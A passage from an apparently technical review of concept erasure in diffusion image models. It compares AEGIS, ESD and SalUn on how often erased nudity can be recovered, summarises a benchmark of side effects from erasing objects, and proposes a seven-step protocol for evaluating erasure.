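In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase "nudity" and measured how far the model's noise predictions moved for that word and four related ones. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little, so most of these related meanings remained in the model.

AEGIS therefore searches for a text vector near the centre of the family and uses it to set the target for the erasure. It repeats the search during training because the centre moves as the model changes. To protect other concepts, it checks whether each training step would move the weights further from their original values and, if so, removes some or all of the component that would do this. It needs no list of those concepts and no extra pictures. The projection is the same one that other methods apply to latent directions,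 but AEGIS applies it to changes in the weights.

Three tests that tried to recover erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded in 12.1%, 8.5% and 3.5% of cases with AEGIS, compared with 87.9%, 73.2% and 69.7% with ESD. SalUn came closest to AEGIS, at 19.9%, 11.3% and 7.0%, but its FID (lower is better) was 33.6, compared with 17.4 for AEGIS and 16.7 for the original model. AEGIS therefore greatly reduces recovery but doesn't prevent it, and image quality drops only slightly.

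These results can't be compared with those of *VisualErase*. Both papers ran a recovery test of the same name on STEREO, but it succeeded in 45.8% of cases in *AEGIS* and in none in *VisualErase*. The prompts or the judges must have differed, since even the unaltered model scored 100% in one paper and 40.7% in the other. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a program that evaluates twelve erasure methods on the same nine measures. Eleven of the twelve start from the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

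### Damage that a test for the target doesn't show

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* measures what else changes when an object is erased from an image generator. Its benchmark uses 79 everyday objects in 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture. A prompt can add a size, a colour and a material to the object, each with three possible values or none. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. The researchers tested six erasure methods, including UCE, MACE and ESD, and generated four pictures per prompt with each model. They evaluated the pictures with CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures, to avoid relying on a single evaluator. The results from the four evaluators differed by no more than about three percentage points.

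Before erasure, about 92% of the pictures showed the object in the prompt. Afterwards, the erased objects and their variants still appeared in 23% to 35% of pictures, depending on the method. The concepts that should have survived appeared in only 53% to 68%, with UCE preserving them best. Erasure did the most damage to concepts close to the target. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

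The benchmark also measures how often an erased object's attributes appear on another object, using prompts that mention both objects, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". The original model gave the second object the wrong attribute in about 35% of pictures. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 62%. In one example, the bench disappeared and the bird turned wooden, because the model's attention to the word "wooden" had shifted from the part of the picture with the bench to the part with the bird. A test that checked only for benches would count this picture as a success.

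None of the six methods subtracts a direction measured from sampled images, so the numbers may not apply to methods such as CASteer. The benchmark also covers only objects and three easily checked kinds of attribute, not faces or styles.

### A protocol for a sound test

1. **Write down the target and its neighbours before erasing anything.** For glasses, decide whether sunglasses count, and list what must survive, such as age, gender, eyebrows and hats.
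2. **Use different judges for labelling and scoring.** Choose a scoring classifier with different training data, and have people check several hundred pictures without knowing which generator made them. Report how often the classifier disagrees with them.
3. **Count enough pictures and give the uncertainty.** If none of n pictures shows the attribute, report an upper limit of 3/n instead of zero. For text-to-image models, use many wordings and several starting noises for each.
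4. **Compare matched pictures.** Generate from the same codes or starting noise before and after, and count every attribute that changed, both in pictures that had the target and in those that didn't.
5. **Measure each group separately.** Report FID for each group with equal sample sizes, and test the target's closest neighbours by name. Check that attributes in the prompt stay with the right objects.
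6. **Have someone else try to recover the attribute.** Compare the result with the original model under the same search and with the original model when nobody is searching.
7. **Run every method under the same conditions.** Use the same base model, prompts and judges, include the unaltered model, and repeat the erasure with new samples and a new random seed.
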